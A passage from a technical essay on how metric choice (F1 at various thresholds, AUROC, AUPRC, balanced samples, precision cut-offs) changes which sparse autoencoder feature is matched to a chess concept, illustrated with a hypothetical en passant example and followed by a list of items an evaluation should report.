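| A, t = 0.5 | 300 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| B, t = 0 | 400 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B, t = 0.2 | 350 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
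| B, t = 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C, t = 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10.0% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| C, t = 0.2 | 950 | 6,000 | 7.0% | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| C, t = 0.5 | 600 | 3,000 | 3.6% | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

C's recall at t = 0 must be 1.00, because C fires after every two-square pawn advance and en passant is legal only right after one.

At t = 0, B detects its own subtype of en passant with an F1 of 0.99, and C detects "Black has just moved a pawn two squares" with an F1 of 1.00. Oikarinen and colleagues group most bad explanations into two kinds, too generic and too specific. The label "en passant is legal" is too generic for B and too specific for C, but these mismatches don't show up in B's precision of 0.98 or C's recall of 1.00.

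### Which feature wins

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at t = 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.18 | B |
| F1 at t = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| Best F1 over the three thresholds | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.26 | A |
| AUPRC, step formula | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |
| Recall at t = 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | C |
| AUROC, interpolated | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.97 | C |
| F1 at t = 0 on a balanced sample | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.96 | C |

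The matching feature changes from B to A because of A's weak activations. Of A's 3,000 firings at t = 0, 2,000 are no stronger than 20% of its maximum, and en passant is legal in only 100 of those. Raising t to 0.2 removes all 2,000. B has few weak false alarms, so the higher threshold mainly removes correct firings.

An evaluator who searches over thresholds will therefore pick A. *ProtSAE* (2025), a study of SAEs for protein language models, uses this kind of search, trying eight thresholds between 0 and 0.8 for each concept and keeping the one with the highest F1.

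C has the highest AUROC because each miss counts far more than each false alarm when a concept is rare. At t = 0, C raises 6,900 more false alarms than A, but A misses 100 cases and C misses none. At this base rate, 100 misses count as much as 9,900 false alarms.

The AUROC values in the table are interpolated because three thresholds don't give the full order of the activations. The missing order can't change which feature wins, because A's AUROC must lie between 0.946 and 0.949 and C's between 0.956 and 0.986. AUPRC also uses all the thresholds, but C ranks last on it because most of C's strongest activations are false alarms.

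Balancing the sample also favours C. If the evaluator keeps all 1,000 positions with en passant and a random 1,000 without it, C's false alarms fall from 9,000 to about 91 and A's from 2,100 to about 21. C's remaining disadvantage in false alarms is smaller than its advantage in recall. C also scores higher on this sample at t = 0.2 (0.94 against 0.89) and at t = 0.5 (0.74 against 0.46), so searching for a better threshold wouldn't help A.

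*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar bias with language-model tokens. A language model writes a short rule for a set of tokens and, in a separate query, picks out the held-out tokens that satisfy it. The held-out samples contain a fixed number of tokens from each group, which the paper says favours broad rules. The paper therefore computes F1 on the whole test vocabulary for one group of letter-related token sets.

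Even partly balancing a sample can change which feature has the highest F1. If recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, B has the highest F1 at t = 0 for base rates below about 1.7%, A between 1.7% and 38%, and C above 38%. Randomly discarding half of the positions without en passant raises the base rate from 1% to 2%. This puts A ahead of B, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.57, even though the features and the threshold stay the same.

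### What each winner suggests about the model

The SAE has a general feature for en passant, since A detects 80% of all cases at t = 0.2. A reader who learns only that B won could miss this and conclude that the SAE just splits en passant into subtypes. Scoring at t = 0 measures only how well a feature matches the concept when any activation counts, however weak.

This can still be the right question for an experiment that sets a feature to zero everywhere, because doing so removes weak activations along with strong ones. Setting A to zero would change the model's activations at 3,000 positions, and White can't capture en passant in 2,100 of them. Any effect on the model's play there would have nothing to do with a legal en passant capture.

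If A wins, it is reasonable to treat A as the SAE's general en passant feature for activations above 20% of the maximum, where it is right four times out of five. But two thirds of A's firings are weaker than that, and en passant is legal in only 5% of them. The F1 of 0.80 gives no information about what those weaker firings represent. The best F1 over thresholds shows which single feature makes the best detector after tuning, but most of that feature's activity can remain unexplained.

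C's scores of 0.97 and 0.96 are the most misleading. C only shows that the model represents a two-square advance, which it could often get from the last move in the transcript. Scores this high suggest that the model computes whether White can capture, which also depends on where the white pawns are and whether the capture would expose White's king. An AUROC of 0.97 means that C usually ranks a position with en passant above one without it. Most positions without en passant don't follow a two-square advance, so they are easy to rank correctly.

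To separate A from C, the evaluator could score them only on the 9,000 positions where Black has just moved a pawn two squares and White can't capture it en passant. C fires on all of these positions at t = 0. A has only 200 false alarms in total at t = 0.2, so it fires on at most about 2% of them.

Jiao and colleagues use the combination that favours C, ranking the features of their Maia-2 SAEs by AUROC on balanced positions. En passant isn't among their 172 concepts. They keep the top 100 features for each concept, so a feature like A would probably be kept too, ranked just behind one like C. The ranking would be riskier if they kept only the top feature and named it after the concept.

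Maia-2's input also includes the en passant square, castling rights and the side to move, so an en passant feature in that model might do little more than copy the input. The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied receives only the transcript, so it has to infer from the moves whether an en passant capture is possible. Equal scores on the two models would therefore be evidence of different things.

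### Applying the precision rule

Now suppose the evaluator accepts every feature with a precision of at least 0.95. Only B passes at t = 0 and t = 0.2. A also passes at t = 0.5, and C doesn't pass at any threshold. This rule finds features that can be trusted when they fire, but it ignores how often they miss the concept. When B fires, en passant is almost always legal. When B doesn't fire, that is little evidence that the capture is illegal, because B fails to fire in 600 of the 1,000 positions where it is legal.

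The table isn't enough to work out how well A and B do together. At t = 0.5, A fires correctly in 300 positions and B in 200. The pooled F1 is 0.46 if B's 200 are all among A's 300, and 0.66 if there is no overlap. B alone at t = 0 has an F1 of 0.57, so whether pooling improves on that depends on the overlap.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* varies the required precision instead of fixing it at 0.95. It counts any activation above zero as a firing and plots the combined recall of all the features that qualify. In the example, this curve would start at 1.00, when the requirement is low enough for C to qualify. Once only A and B qualify, recall is between 0.90 and 1.00. Above a required precision of 0.30, only B qualifies, and recall drops to 0.40. The curve shows that, at this activation threshold, only features that are often wrong find the 600 cases that B misses, which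 a single precision cut-off would not show. Repeating the analysis at t = 0.2 would show that A keeps a recall of 0.80 up to a required precision of 0.80.

Recall also depends on what counts as one case. *InterPLM* (2024) matches SAE features from a protein language model to annotated regions of proteins. Many of the features fire on only a small part of a region, so the paper computes precision for each amino acid but recall for each region. One feature correctly marks two amino acids in every region tested, so its adjusted recall is 1.0.

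In a chess model with one token per square, an evaluator might label three squares for each en passant capture: the two pawns' squares and the empty square where the capturing pawn lands. A feature that fires on one of the three squares for every capture has a recall of 0.33 by square and 1.00 by capture. Scoring by capture corrects for features that mark only part of each case, but it wouldn't help B, which misses 600 captures altogether.

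### The en passant feature in a real model

The published scores for en passant are much closer to each other than those in the example. On the trained chess model, Karvonen and colleagues' coverage is 0.90, their board reconstruction score is 0.92, and the linear probe's F1 is 0.96. With random weights, the reconstruction score and the probe's F1 are both 0.00.

An F1 of 0.90 requires precision and recall to both be at least 0.82. The best real feature is therefore unlike B, which misses most cases, and unlike C, which is usually wrong when it fires. We can infer this only because the F1 is so high. The best fork feature has an F1 of 0.38, so either its precision or its recall could be as low as 0.23, and the other could be as high as 1.00.

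Karvonen and colleagues also show an "en passant available" feature, which they matched subjectively by reading the inputs that activate it most. This method would probably rule out C, because White has a legal en passant capture in only 17% of the positions where C exceeds half its maximum. But almost all of the strongest activations of both A and B are correct, so the method couldn't tell them apart unless the reader noticed that B's examples all come from two columns.

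### What to report

Each item in the next table prevents a mistake readers could make with the example. The middle column gives the values for A at t = 0.2.

| Item | Value for A | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% in the scored sample | C's balanced F1 of 0.96 also holds in ordinary games, where it is 0.18 |
| Number of positives | 1,000 positions | B's precision of 1.00 at t = 0.5 is equally reliable with 200 firings or with four |
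| Firing rate | 1.0% | C is specific to en passant because its recall is 1.00, although it fires ten times as often as the concept is true |
| Threshold and how the evaluator chose it | t = 0.2, the best of three by F1 | The SAE has no general en passant feature, because B wins at t = 0 |
| Precision and recall separately | 0.80 and 0.80 | A behaves alike at t = 0 and t = 0.5, because its F1 is 0.45 and 0.46 |
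| Always-on baseline | F1 of 0.02 | An F1 of 0.99 for "en passant is not legal" is impressive, although firing on every position scores 0.995 |
| Matching rule | Highest F1 over the thresholds tried | Two studies disagree about the model when they only used different rules |
| Held-out score with interval | Needs new games, with an interval of about ±0.02 for 1,000 positives | A's lead over B is equally certain in a sample with 20 positives |

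The number of matching features also depends on the matching rule. Requiring both precision and recall to be at least 0.9 gives no matches at any of the three thresholds. Requiring a precision of at least 0.95 at t = 0 gives one match, and requiring an AUROC above 0.9 gives two. A paper that reports only the number of matches could therefore correctly report zero, one or two for the same SAE.

The interval matters most when positives are scarce. With 20 positives instead of 1,000 and the same rates, A's best F1 of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.94, and B's best of 0.57 one of about 0.35 to 0.79. These intervals overlap, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that B is better without comparing the two directly on the same resampled games. (The calculation assumes independent positions. This is less of a stretch for en passant than for most concepts, because the right to capture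 expires after one move.)

The usual way of computing such an interval can also fail. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated classifiers with a base rate of 10% and checked how often a 95% bootstrap interval for F1 contained the true value. When the bootstrap was regularised with a pseudo-count (a small amount added to the counts), this coverage was almost always close to 95% and consistently better than with the plain version. En passant has a base rate of 1% in the example, so an evaluator would need to repeat the simulation at that rate before relying on either version.

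*RumiFold* (2026), which trains SAEs on a protein-folding language model, builds a baseline into its matching rule. To earn a label, a feature must predict the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. By this rule, 13.7% of the features in one SAE get a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. The 1.1% is the rate at which the procedure assigns labels when there is nothing to find. *RumiFold* counts missing annotations as negatives, so some apparent false positives may be correct. Labels computed from the rules of chess don't have this problem.

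### A published evaluation checked against the list

Among the board-game studies, Cao and colleagues come closest to reporting the full list, although they report more about their illegal-move detector than about their SAE features. For the SAEs, they give the threshold grid, the coverage formula, the precision rule with its minimum of 10 positions, and the number of held-out games. They chose the eight SAEs for their main comparison by sparsity instead of by score, so those results are less inflated by selection than the best of several hundred would be.

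They don't report the base rate or number of positives for each square, the firing rates of the matched features, or separate precision and recall. They also don't include an always-on baseline or give intervals for coverage or reconstruction. A reader can't tell why an SAE's reconstruction score is low, or whether a small difference between two SAEs would hold on other games.

The missing base rates matter less in Othello than in chess. Every game in the main Othello corpus has exactly 60 moves, so a reader can work out how full the board is at each point and estimate an average base rate. The same estimate isn't possible for en passant in chess, because its frequency depends on how people play.

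Cao and colleagues report nearly everything on the list for the illegal-move detector: its threshold and how they chose it, the share of illegal moves flagged, the share of legal moves not flagged, a measured chance level, and intervals from resampling whole games. They don't report its precision at the model's actual rate of illegal moves. Without that, a reader could take an AUROC of about 0.68 to mean that an alarm is probably correct, although nearly every alarm in the model's own games would be false.
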